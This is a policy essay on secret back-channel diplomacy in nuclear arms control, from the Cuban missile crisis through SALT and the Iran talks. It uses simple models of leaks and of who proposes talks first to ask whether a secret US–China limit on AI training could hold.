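On Saturday 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev publicly offered to remove his nuclear missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. President Kennedy was willing to do this, but not publicly. That evening he sent Khrushchev a formal letter promising not to invade Cuba, and had his brother Robert, the attorney general, give the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, a further assurance in person. According to Dobrynin's cable about the meeting, published by the National Security Archive, Robert Kennedy said that the president could withdraw the Jupiters in four or five months but could not say so publicly, because NATO had formally approved the missiles and an announcement would tear the alliance apart. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his missiles. Two days after that, Dobrynin reported that Robert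 Kennedy had confirmed the understanding, provided that nobody linked it to Cuba (Dobrynin, 1962, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*).

The participants disagree even about how many Americans knew of the offer. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three people in Washington knew besides him and his brother. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, later counted six people at the meeting that approved it, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, counted nine.

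Secrecy let Khrushchev gain something from retreating without making Kennedy look as if he had sold out an ally. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argue that this private offer, combined with the threat of force, succeeded where the threat alone might have failed. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein found that the documents available to him did not reveal what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had held out. Dean Rusk, the former secretary of state, disclosed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a fallback in which the United Nations would publicly propose the trade. A public bargain was therefore possible, though it would have hurt Kennedy more at home and in NATO.

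Keeping the deal secret made it harder to carry out. The National Security Archive (2023) describes how the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, put a Pentagon lawyer in charge of removing the missiles and told him not to ask why. To draw less attention to the withdrawal from Turkey, the United States also had to withdraw its Jupiters from Italy, which Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed. Turkish generals were reluctant until Washington reversed planned cuts in military aid. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, about four weeks later than Robert Kennedy had promised.

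Kennedy and his aides also misled others about how the crisis had ended. Within hours of the settlement, the president gave three of his predecessors a false account of it, according to the History News Network. Sorensen edited Robert Kennedy's memoir after Robert's death and removed an explicit reference to the deal, but didn't admit doing so until 1989. For more than 25 years, leaders who studied the crisis could easily have concluded that firmness alone had worked.

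No technical expert took part in the meeting with Dobrynin, but this hardly mattered because the Jupiters were obsolete and anyone could check whether they had gone. Military planners later had to reassign the targets of all 45 missiles in Italy and Turkey, which they expected to take 90 days.

### The test ban, 1963

Kennedy and Khrushchev kept writing to each other after the Cuban missile crisis, partly about a ban on nuclear tests. Their governments had been negotiating one in Geneva since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders saw this as a pretext for spying.

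In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He thought this would be enough because he understood that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had asked for two to four in an informal conversation. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to approve the offer. He later complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders, that the Americans had made him look foolish.

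The leaders made progress by setting aside the problem of underground tests. In the spring of 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev proposing to send senior envoys to Moscow, and he accepted. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University, in which he also promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In July Khrushchev publicly proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests without entering the other's territory. The delegations in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks. Kennedy restricted the cables from Moscow to a small group of officials, but the talks were public knowledge. The Senate held open hearings and approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

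This treaty might well have come about without the private letters. The United States and Britain had proposed a similar limited ban in Geneva in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. A text already existed, so the negotiators mainly needed Khrushchev to change his mind. The letters probably helped, but so did the fright of the missile crisis and Kennedy's public speech.

Experts had also done much of the technical work in advance. In 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect tests, and scientific advisers went to Moscow in 1963. The negotiators therefore knew which tests they could ban without inspectors. The confusion over Dean's numbers made it harder to ban underground tests too, though the Senate might have rejected any number of inspections that Khrushchev would accept. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground until the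 early 1990s.

Open ratification had its own drawback, because the American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up an energetic programme of underground tests. Kissinger told Nixon in a 1970 memo that the test ban had triggered substantial increases in some military programmes. The arms-control specialist Michael Krepon quotes the memo in *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

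### Kissinger and Dobrynin, 1971–72

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and deadlocked within about a year. The Soviet Union wanted to begin by limiting only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. Nixon refused unless the Soviets also stopped adding to their fast-growing force of offensive missiles.

On 9 January 1971 Kissinger offered, through his private channel to Dobrynin, to accept an ABM agreement if both sides started no new land-based missiles while they negotiated a fuller limit. When Dobrynin asked how a limit on submarines would work, Kissinger said he had "no specific proposal to make", according to his *Memorandum of Conversation*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. A second *Memorandum of Conversation* from the same collection describes Dobrynin's follow-up questions later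 that month. Kissinger said that the freeze would cover the number of missiles but not their quality, because nobody could verify a freeze on quality, and that he was open to any of three versions of the ABM limit. Leaving so many details open made it easier to agree on the principle.

Nixon and Kissinger hid the channel from the secretaries of state and defense and from Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, a study of Nixon's secret White House recordings, they did so because they thought officials would leak or settle for too little, and because Nixon wanted the credit to go to him, not to Smith or the State Department.

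The channel did give Kissinger information that Smith lacked. Smith repeatedly told the White House that the Soviet Union really wanted to ban ABM systems altogether. According to a later *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian, Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow was discussing such a ban with Smith only to avoid blame for rejecting it, and asked Kissinger not to propose one.

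In May 1971 Vladimir Semenov, Smith's Soviet counterpart, described terms to him that closely resembled Kissinger's secret offer, partly in a five-hour conversation on a boat. Smith did not know what his own government had offered, and he reported the terms to Washington as a new Soviet proposal. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces the telephone call in which Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that he now had to send Smith a formal reply without being able to explain where the terms had come from. Dobrynin insisted that the Soviet delegation knew nothing about the secret channel, but Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk that Soviet negotiators did know and sometimes tried to exploit their advantage.

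On 20 May the two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and agree on some limits on offensive weapons together with it. Kissinger had wanted the word "simultaneously" in the Soviet premier's private letter but accepted Dobrynin's assurance that the letter implied it. When the formal talks resumed, the Soviet delegation said it would discuss the freeze on offensive weapons only after the two sides had fully negotiated the ABM agreement.

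Smith learned about the channel over breakfast the day before the announcement. According to his *Memorandum of Conversation*, also published by the Office of the Historian, he thought the result was good but criticised the loose drafting and told Kissinger he could take no responsibility for it. He noted that Kissinger "knew who would be blamed if anything went wrong".

Submarine missiles, which Kissinger had left open in January 1971, became one of the hardest disputes. In January 1972 Kissinger told Smith in a *Backchannel Message* that Dobrynin seemed to prefer a limit on missiles over a limit on boats. He then had to send a correction, because Dobrynin had indicated the opposite. In March, according to the transcript Krepon quotes, Nixon asked whether the United States even wanted submarine missiles in the agreement. Kissinger said he didn't think so but could not see how to go against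 the Joint Chiefs.

When Nixon reached Moscow for the summit in May 1972, the two sides were working with a Soviet ceiling of 950 missiles on 62 modern submarines. How much this would restrain the Soviet Union depended on the baseline, the number of submarines it could have before it had to retire an old missile for each new one. On 21 May Kissinger (1972) cabled Smith that the baseline could not be 48 submarines if that counted only the newest classes. He thought it should be 41 to 43. But the *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit, published by the Office of the Historian, records that Nixon confirmed the figure of 48 new submarines to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The only other Americans present were Kissinger and an aide who took notes. Smith's delegation was in Helsinki, and the interpreter was Brezhnev's.

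Kissinger spent part of the summit trying to repair the submarine terms. He warned Soviet officials that the Senate would not approve an agreement that ignored the missiles on older boats, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*. He also argued with Smith about how much those missiles mattered, pointing out in a 25 May cable published by the Office of the Historian that the 60 missiles on old diesel submarines made up less than 3% of the Soviet force and that the boats had to surface to fire them. The final protocol set the baseline at 740 missiles on nuclear-powered submarines, which excluded the diesel boats. Kissinger was probably right that they mattered little militarily, but he had to settle the question in days because he had neglected it for the previous sixteen months.

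Losing the limit on missile size was more serious. Brezhnev told Nixon that neither side should significantly increase the size of its missiles or of its silos, the underground shafts that house them. They discussed defining "significantly" as 10% or 15%, and Nixon suggested leaving the details to "professors". The final agreement limited increases in the size of silos but not of missiles. The Soviet Union later fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into modified silos, and American critics attacked SALT for permitting it. A delegation in the room might have got Brezhnev's remark into writing that day, though Soviet officials could still have overruled it.

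Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, later told the National Security Archive that the delegations could have reached a similar result if their governments had authorised them to explore the same compromise. He had an interest in defending his colleagues, but the argument is plausible because the breakthrough required both leaders to accept an exchange, not a technical discovery. However, Washington's bureaucracy was divided, and the compromise might have leaked before Moscow answered. The front channel alone would probably have produced an ABM treaty, perhaps later, with a weaker or more carefully drafted freeze.

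The editor of the Office of the Historian volume found that messages between Smith and Kissinger often show miscommunication or outright misunderstanding. In his memoir, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*, Smith complains of a "random process of high-level and somewhat erratic participation". Krepon thinks the deception did not improve the outcome and contributed to a backlash two years later, although he calls the agreements historic. They set the two countries' first limits on their main nuclear forces and created a confidential commission to handle complaints about compliance.

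### A walk in the woods, 1982

Paul Nitze, who had also served on the SALT delegation, later led the American side in talks in Geneva on intermediate-range missiles in Europe. He and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, were making no progress. On 16 July 1982 they drove into the Jura mountains, went for a walk and worked out a package on their own. Each country would have 75 launchers for these missiles in Europe. The American launchers would carry four slow cruise missiles each, and the Soviet launchers would carry one missile each, with three warheads. The United States would also give up its plan to deploy the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

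Neither government had authorised the offer, so this was not a back-channel in the usual sense. Nitze had told Eugene Rostow, the head of the American arms control agency, what he intended to do, but President Reagan learned of the package only afterwards. Because they spoke alone, Nitze and Kvitsinsky could make concessions that their instructions forbade and describe the result as a joint exploration rather than anyone's proposal.

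Both governments rejected it. Pentagon officials objected that the United States would give up its fast missile while the Soviet Union kept its own, and Reagan agreed with them. In September Kvitsinsky returned with Moscow's refusal. The press reported the story in January 1983, after Reagan had dismissed Rostow. Helmut Schmidt, the former chancellor of West Germany, where the Pershings were to be based, complained that Washington had rejected the package without consulting him.

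The front channel did no better in the short run. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. But in 1987, acknowledged delegations completed a treaty that eliminated all ground-based missiles of this kind and allowed inspectors into both countries. Reagan's officials could claim that patience had won them a better deal than Nitze's. However, that deal depended on Mikhail Gorbachev coming to power in 1985, which nobody could have counted on in 1982.

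Nitze lacked the political authority that Kissinger had in 1971. Technical ignorance did not cause this failure, since he had worked on nuclear strategy for decades and the package had exact numbers.

### Oman, 2012–13

American and Iranian officials first met secretly in Oman in July 2012 to discuss Iran's nuclear programme. A more senior American team, led by William Burns of the State Department, went in March 2013. Iran was also negotiating publicly with six powers, including the United States, but two rounds in Kazakhstan that spring made little progress. The secret talks sped up after Hassan Rouhani, who had promised better relations with the West, won Iran's presidency in June.

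In private, Burns could explore letting Iran keep enriching uranium under strict limits, an offer that would have caused an uproar in Congress. Enrichment makes fuel for reactors but can also make material for bombs. Secrecy also let the Iranians talk directly to a government that their hardliners considered an enemy. President Obama told Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, about the talks only at the end of September, and the other five powers also learned of them late. When the American and Iranian draft reached the public talks in Geneva in November, the French foreign minister objected to parts of it and the ministers went home without a deal. They returned two weeks later and signed an interim agreement on 24 November, the same day the press revealed the Oman talks.

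The American team included Robert Einhorn, a specialist in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, who took part in the March talks, and James Timbie, a physicist who had worked on arms control since the SALT years and joined later. In 2015 the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and the head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, both nuclear scientists, dealt with technical questions in the open talks. The agreement of July 2015 set limits on quantities that inspectors could measure: Iran could enrich uranium in about 5,000 centrifuges and keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

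President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He objected that some limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles. Good technical drafting had made the terms checkable, but the agreement's American opponents still rejected it. Secrecy explains only part of the hostility to the agreement. Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Back Channel Negotiations and Dangerous Waiting*, mention Netanyahu's failed campaign against the deal as a consequence of not consulting him, but concede that he would have objected anyway.

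The six powers might have reached an interim agreement without Oman, because sanctions were hurting Iran and its voters had chosen Rouhani. It would probably have taken longer, since the most difficult American concession would have come up in front of five other governments, any of which could have leaked it.

### The cost of speaking first

Enemies may both want to negotiate and still fail to start, because whoever asks first looks desperate. Mukharji and Zeckhauser model this problem as a game in which two governments each choose whether to propose talks or wait. If both propose, each gets 8 points. If only one does, it gets 6 and the other gets 10. If both wait, each loses 1 point because of the risk of an accidental attack, and they play another round. A point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now.

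Each government would like to wait while the other proposes, but neither can convincingly commit to waiting forever. The game has an equilibrium in which each government waits with a probability of two-thirds. Proposing is then worth 6 × ⅔ + 8 × ⅓, or about 6.67 points, and waiting is worth the same, so neither has a reason to change. The chance that at least one will propose in any period is only about 56%. Both would be better off if they both proposed, since each would then get 8 points.

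A back-channel helps by reducing the disadvantage of going first. Suppose a private approach halves that disadvantage, so that a lone proposer gets 7 points and the other government gets 9. Each then waits only about 45% of the time. The chance of a proposal in the first period rises to 79%, and each government can expect about 7.5 points from the game.

Greater danger can also help in this model. If each side lost 2 points per period of waiting instead of 1, they would propose sooner, and the value of the original game would rise from 6.67 to about 6.94. This is not a reason for a government to make a crisis worse, because the result holds only if both sides understand the danger and respond as the model assumes, and a real accident could do far more harm than the loss of a few points.

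The model assumes that talks always benefit both sides and that any proposal leads to talks. It leaves out spoilers, leaks and rejected offers. It also leaves out the possibility that a government pretends to negotiate while it builds more weapons, although Mukharji and Zeckhauser discuss whether North Korea was doing this in 2017. Most importantly for arms control, the 8 points do not depend on who negotiates or how well they draft the terms. The model can explain why Kissinger and Dobrynin broke a deadlock in 1971, but not why they were still arguing about submarines in 1972.

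Mukharji and Zeckhauser finished their paper in April 2018, when Trump was preparing to meet the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un. They believed back-channels had helped arrange the meeting but thought North Korea highly unlikely to give up its weapons. The leaders met in Singapore that June, but their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement. Private contact may have settled who should speak first, but the two governments still disagreed about what to limit.

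### What goes wrong without experts

Leaving out technical experts did the most damage when the terms were complicated. The Jupiter understanding worked without them because it required one visible action. But SALT covered different kinds of submarines, missiles and silos, and a small change in wording could permit hundreds of weapons.

Leaders who negotiate without experts may not know what they have conceded. Nixon and Brezhnev could agree that missiles should not become significantly larger, but somebody had to decide whether to measure a missile's length, its volume or the weight it could carry. Bringing experts also gives one side an advantage if the other brings none. At the Moscow summit, Kissinger bargained over submarines with Leonid Smirnov, who supervised the Soviet arms industry, while the American specialists waited in Helsinki.

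The people left out of secret talks must also complete the agreement. Smith had to turn the vague announcement of May 1971 into a treaty without having heard the conversations needed to interpret it. Kissinger had told Dobrynin that the formal talks could fill in the details, but each delegation did so in the way that suited its own country.

Experts do not guarantee a good result, and they can make agreement harder. An analysis printed in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* argued that the Americans treated SALT too much as a technical problem, while the Soviet Union treated it as a political one. Garthoff thinks SALT's greatest failure happened in the front channel. In 1970 the American delegation proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads, but on terms so onerous that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The delegation demanded inspections that the Americans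 did not yet know how to carry out, when a ban on testing might have been enough.

The Oman talks suggest a compromise: including a few experts in the secret talks from the start. Two or three specialists add little to the risk of a leak, and an AI limit would need them more than the Jupiter deal did. A US president and Xi could quickly agree not to let training runs grow "significantly", but an engineer would ask whether the limit covered one run or several linked ones, and whether it counted the computing power used to improve a model after its initial training.

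### How far to trust the record

Secret talks that fail are less likely to enter the record than those that succeed, which makes back-channels look more effective than they are. Suppose governments made 20 secret attempts and 8 succeeded. If historians eventually learned of all the successes but only 3 of the 12 failures, the success rate would appear to be 73% instead of 40%. The walk in the woods, a secret attempt that failed, might never have become known if nobody had talked to the press. Failures in public talks are usually visible, so a simple comparison of secret and public talks also favours secrecy.

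Leaders may turn to secrecy when a dispute is especially hard or politically dangerous. Kennedy had hours to prevent a war in 1962, and Obama was dealing with a country that had had no diplomatic relations with the United States for over thirty years. If so, back-channels should fail more often than front channels even when they help, and their record understates how useful they are. But leaders may also open or speed up a back-channel because they sense that the other side is ready for a deal, as the Americans did with the Oman talks after Rouhani's election, and that would make secrecy look more effective than it is.

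Memoirs tend to favour secret diplomacy because most are written by the people who conducted it. In his foreword to *Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger credits his channel with the SALT breakthrough, an agreement on Berlin and Nixon's visit to Moscow, but he does not have to show that ordinary diplomats would have failed. Smith and Garthoff had the opposite incentive because the channel had bypassed them. Records made at the time are more reliable but not neutral. Dobrynin wrote his cable for his superiors, and Kissinger wrote many of the American accounts of his own meetings.

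These biases do not simply cancel out, and nobody knows how many secret attempts are missing, so the five cases cannot provide a success rate. They moderately support the claim that secrecy helps leaders make offers they could not make in public, most clearly in the talks over the Jupiter missiles and in Oman. They are weaker evidence that secrecy was necessary, since a front-channel agreement was plausible in most of them. The evidence that excluding experts harms a technical agreement comes mainly from SALT, but it is unusually direct because the documents record the mistakes as the negotiators made them.

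## Why do secret agreements break down?

American leaders struck nuclear bargains in private, but only the Jupiter understanding stayed secret after both sides had accepted it. It was unusually easy to keep because the United States only had to remove some obsolete missiles once. A secret limit on frontier AI would have to last for years, through elections and changes of staff, while the companies it restrained went on building models.

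A secret agreement can break down in four main ways. Someone may expose it, or the leader who made it may lose the power to keep it. Officials may violate terms they don't know about. The two sides may also disagree about what they promised, because they never wrote it down in a form both accept. All of this can happen even if both leaders are sincere. Secrecy also makes deliberate cheating easier.

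### Exposure: the Hoare–Laval plan

In October 1935 Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, imposed economic sanctions on Italy but also approved British and French efforts to find a settlement. The British government won an election in November on a promise to support the League. On 7 and 8 December its foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, met the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, in Paris.

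Hansard (1935), the official report of Parliament, contains Hoare's description of the plan they worked out. Italy would keep part of the province of Tigre and gain a strip of desert, and Italian officials would take a leading part in running a large southern area under League supervision. Abyssinia would recover some occupied territory and get a port on the Red Sea. Hoare disliked many features of the plan but provisionally agreed to it because the League was about to consider an oil embargo, and he had reports that Italy would treat one as an act of war.

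The terms reached the French newspapers almost at once. According to Papers Past's *Leakage in Paris*, the British press then concentrated on an unofficial and partial version. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the House of Commons that the press reports differed in substance from the real proposals, but he refused to say how. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reports that, even in the view of the pro-government Daily Telegraph, ministers could have calmed their own supporters with a plain denial. But correcting the false details would have confirmed the true ones, and Baldwin did not want to publish the plan before Italy and Abyssinia had considered it.

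The government was also poorly prepared to defend the plan. Cabinet members had apparently received the essential documents less than an hour before they met to decide on it, according to The Spectator's *The Week in Parliament* (1935). In a telegram of 11 December, Bingham described the position of Anthony Eden, the minister for League affairs, as almost untenable. Hoare had gone abroad on his doctor's orders, and an accident delayed his return. By the time he could explain the terms to the House, on 19 December, he had resigned and the plan had been abandoned. Italian troops took the Abyssinian capital the following May.

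The plan was still a proposal when it leaked, so the case shows how exposure can destroy a secret draft, not a concluded agreement. The leak was probably not the only cause of the failure. Many voters would have objected to rewarding an invader however they heard about it, and the League would have had to discuss the plan anyway. But because of the leak, the public first judged an inaccurate version, while the minister who could best explain the real terms was out of the country. Two governments with a secret limit on AI would need an agreed text and an explanation ready to publish on the day of a leak.

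### Nixon's assurances to Thieu

In the autumn of 1972, President Nixon wanted Nguyen Van Thieu, the president of South Vietnam, to accept a peace agreement that would leave North Vietnamese troops in the South. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vietnam* (1975) reproduces Nixon's private letters to Thieu. On 14 November Nixon gave Thieu his "absolute assurance" that he intended to take "swift and severe retaliatory action" if North Vietnam broke the agreement. Nixon argued that this assurance mattered far more than anything the agreement could say about the troops. A month later he threatened to make peace without Thieu. The parties signed the agreement in Paris in January 1973.

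Nixon could not keep such a promise alone. He admitted in the November letter that he would need public support to respond effectively, but the public had not seen the letter. Later in 1973 Congress banned American combat in Indochina, and in August 1974 Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal.

Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, described the American commitment quite differently. In a January 1975 message to Congress, reproduced in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Indochina*, Ford wrote that the United States had in effect told the South Vietnamese that it would not defend them with American forces, only give them the means to defend themselves. It is unclear whether Ford had read Nixon's letters by then. That April, Senator Henry Jackson alleged that secret agreements existed and complained that nobody knew when Ford had learned of them all. According to Time's *Seeking the Last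 Exit from Viet Nam*, Jackson did not know exactly what Nixon had promised, but the White House conceded that there had been private letters.

Ford's press secretary told reporters that Nixon's letters to South Vietnam did not differ in substance from his public statements, and that a 1973 law ruled out a military response anyway. Nixon had warned publicly that the United States would react vigorously to violations, but that was vaguer than the absolute assurance he gave a worried ally in the letters. In Washington on 30 April 1975, the day North Vietnamese troops captured Saigon, former South Vietnamese minister Nguyen Tien Hung released letters from Nixon. The White House still refused to give the Senate copies, and in a reply held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nixon* (1975) it denied that either administration had ever treated the letters as binding.

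Congress might have banned the use of force even if Nixon had published his promise, because most Americans wanted to be out of the war. But Thieu would then have learned how little support the promise had while he could still hold out for better terms. Thieu also gained little of the leverage that Yarhi-Milo expects a secret promise to give its recipient, because Nixon had left office by the time the letters came out and few voters wanted to punish anyone for failing to resume the bombing.

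A binding agreement under international law commits the state, so a new leader inherits it, but a personal assurance may end when the leader who gave it leaves office. Even if a promise is binding, a successor who doesn't know about it can't honour it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi faces no term limit, so Beijing would have more reason than Washington to worry about a secret understanding that depended on the two men.

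### Officials who do not know the terms

An official can carry out a single order without knowing the reason for it, as the Pentagon lawyer who removed the Jupiter missiles did. A continuing limit is harder to apply this way because many people make decisions that affect it. Suppose that Washington and Beijing secretly capped the computing power for training a model. A Pentagon office that had never heard of the cap might unintentionally break it by ordering a model that exceeded it, and a Chinese provincial government might do the same by subsidising a data centre to train such a model.

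The risk of accidentally breaking a secret limit grows with the number of training runs. Suppose a country's developers start 12 very large training runs a year, and each has a 5% chance of breaking a limit that its planners don't know about. The chance of at least one accidental violation in a year is then about 46%. If telling the planners about the limit cut the chance per run to 0.5%, the yearly chance would fall to about 6%.

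The rival would see only the violation, as with an attack during peace talks. It would struggle to tell whether the violation was deliberate, because a government that had cheated would also say it had forgotten to tell its own officials about the agreement.

### When nothing authoritative exists in writing

Leaders who agree orally may later disagree about whether they promised anything. In February 1990, for example, US Secretary of State James Baker told Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move one inch to the east. They were discussing the future of Germany, and the treaty that settled it that September did not mention NATO membership for countries farther east. Russian leaders later accused the West of breaking a promise. American officials answered that Baker had been talking about Germany and that nobody had made a binding commitment. Both governments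 had kept notes of the meeting, but the notes did not resolve the dispute.

A signed document does not always prevent such a dispute. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed minutes of their talks about territorial claims. Bahrain later denied that the minutes were an agreement, and in 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that they were. Two nuclear powers that disagreed about a secret limit on AI would probably not ask a court to interpret it.

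The undefined "minimum guardrails" that Trump described after Shenzhen could lead to an argument of this kind. If a Chinese company released a model that Washington considered dangerous, the two governments would have no common text to consult. A signed text in both languages, with definitions, would make such an argument less likely. But anyone who wanted to expose the agreement could then leak the text, which would be much more convincing than a rumour.

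### What the law allows

In calling for open covenants, Wilson wanted governments to publish their treaties and, after the peace, to have "no private international understandings of any kind," as *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (Deeks, 2017) quotes him. During the First World War, governments had used secret treaties to draw other states into the fighting and to divide the spoils in advance. Russia's new Bolshevik government had begun publishing some of these treaties in November 1917, two months before Wilson spoke. The Covenant of the League of Nations then provided that no treaty would bind its parties until they had registered it.

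Article 102 of the UN Charter is weaker, because an unregistered treaty remains valid and the parties only lose the right to invoke it before UN bodies. If one side breaks the treaty, the other may suspend some of its own obligations or go to a tribunal outside the UN, although a public case would reveal the secret. Governments can avoid the duty to register by making their agreement non-binding. Donaldson's *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* traces how secret treaties persisted even in liberal democracies, which counts against the idea that diplomacy has grown steadily more open.

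The US Congress passed the Case–Zablocki Act in August 1972 because presidents were making binding agreements without the Senate's approval, and sometimes without Congress knowing. Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that the act, which originally covered only binding agreements, was extended in 2022 to some non-binding ones, mainly those likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. Every month the secretary of state must now send the texts to the leaders of both parties in both houses and to two committees. The State Department must also publish most of them, generally within about four months of their taking effect.

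The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* exempts several kinds of text from publication, including any that contain classified information, and lets the secretary send secret material to Congress in a classified annex. The main possibilities are these:

| Commitment | Must Congress receive the text? | Must the public? |
|---|---|---|
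| Binding, with nothing classified | Yes | Usually |
| Binding, with classified information | Yes | No |
| Non-binding but significant, with classified information | Yes | No |
| Non-binding, under the authorities of the Pentagon, armed forces or intelligence agencies | Not under this act | No |
| Non-binding and only spoken | Unclear | Unclear |

A president could therefore classify a limit on AI training and keep it from the public for years, but would normally have to show the text to Congress, including leaders of the other party. The largest gap in this requirement is the exemption for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which some legal scholars think covers many non-binding agreements. It might cover a quiet understanding between two defence ministries about military AI. It doesn't cover every text on that subject, since the State Department has reported a multilateral political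 understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

Another gap is that the act has no explicit rule for non-binding oral agreements, though it requires the government to write down binding ones. If Trump and Xi reached such an understanding in Shenzhen, the government may not have to report it to Congress.

Members of Congress have some power to close these gaps. The chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can bring a non-binding instrument under the act by requesting it in writing, unless the Pentagon or intelligence exemption applies. In April 2025 the senior minority member of the Senate committee used this power to obtain the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had removed. But the act does not always work as intended. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended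 that the State Department make its reports more timely and complete. In August a federal judge allowed the publisher of Lawfare, an online magazine, to pursue a lawsuit over late and missing texts.

Nixon wrote his November letter to Thieu less than three months after the original act became law. Because the White House did not regard the letters as binding, it could argue that the act did not apply. Today the same letter would probably count as a significant non-binding instrument. A president might still try to withhold it by arguing that a promise to bomb rested on the authorities of the armed forces.

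### Commitments in the public's name

The democratic objection to secret agreements is that citizens cannot judge a promise they do not know about, even though they may bear its consequences. In a 1975 speech reported in The Press' *Secret agreement alleged* (1975), Jackson warned that Americans would not have confidence in their government while "the commitments made in their name are not revealed to them". He was running for president at the time, but his point doesn't depend on his motives. Some people could lose their jobs or savings because of a secret limit on AI, and others could wait longer for a model that would have helped them, but none of them would know to vote against the leader responsible.

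Defenders of secrecy reply that it can be temporary. *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo‑Ukrainian War*, from the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program, describes an event where the negotiation scholar Mikhail Troitskiy agreed with Wanis-St. John that negotiators should start in secret and open up later. He suggested that they make limited public commitments that are hard to reverse, and brief legislators and allies privately so the terms don't surprise them. He warned that the deal may fail to win ratification if secrecy lasts too long. *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation, adds that critics may react more strongly to an agreement if they think the process was unfair.

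Deeks defends some agreements that stay secret for longer. The United States makes about a dozen legally binding secret agreements a year, and probably many more non-binding ones. Some protect information, such as the methods behind shared intelligence, whose disclosure would defeat the agreement's purpose. Others spare a partner's national pride. Deeks is more troubled by secrecy when governments expect the public to object or when they doubt that the agreement is legal. Most of the American commitments that have come to light seem consistent with the UN Charter, but Deeks acknowledges that worse ones may have stayed hidden.

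A promise that secrecy will be temporary is much more credible if the leader who benefits from the secrecy cannot extend it alone. The public first saw Nixon's assurances almost two and a half years after he made them, when it was too late for Congress to debate whether to honour them. Two governments could write a publication date into a secret agreement, or make the secrecy lapse unless legislators renewed it. An agreement to limit AI would have to set an early date, because secrecy lasting two years could outlast several generations of models.

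### How many people can keep a secret?

A secret agreement has to stay hidden for much longer than the talks that produced it. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of leaking per year, independently of the others, instead of the 1% per month in the earlier example about negotiations. If 20 people know the secret, the chance that it lasts three years is 0.99^60, or about 55%. If 500 people know it, the chance is 0.99^1500, or roughly one in 3.5 million, and the secret is more likely than not to leak within about seven weeks.

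The assumption that insiders leak independently matters a great deal, because people who work together tend to share opinions about whether an agreement is justified. Suppose that insiders find half of all secret agreements acceptable and never leak them, while in the other half each insider has a 2% chance of leaking in a year. Each insider's average chance of leaking is still 1% a year, but the chance that 500 people will keep a secret for three years rises from practically zero to about 50%. For a large group, whether the insiders approve of the agreement can matter more than how many there are.

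The figure of 1% is also a guess, and some large groups have kept secrets far better than it implies. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, by early 1945, but the British public did not learn of their success against German ciphers until 1974. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking per year, a leak would have been more likely than not within three days. Most of them believed in the war, could be prosecuted for talking, and usually knew only a small part of the work. Even so, one of them passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

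### Keeping a secret inside AI companies

A handful of envoys could negotiate an AI limit, but AI developers would have to carry it out, and the leading ones employ thousands of people. Engineers would notice that managers had cancelled a large training run, finance staff would notice unused computing power, and lawyers would have to check what the company could tell its customers. Even if each employee had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of disclosing the limit in a given year, the chance that 5,000 employees would all keep it secret for three years would be about 22%.

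A government could restrict the details of a secret agreement to staff with security clearances. But many AI researchers are foreign citizens who could not easily get a clearance, and colleagues without clearances would still see the effects of decisions that nobody would explain.

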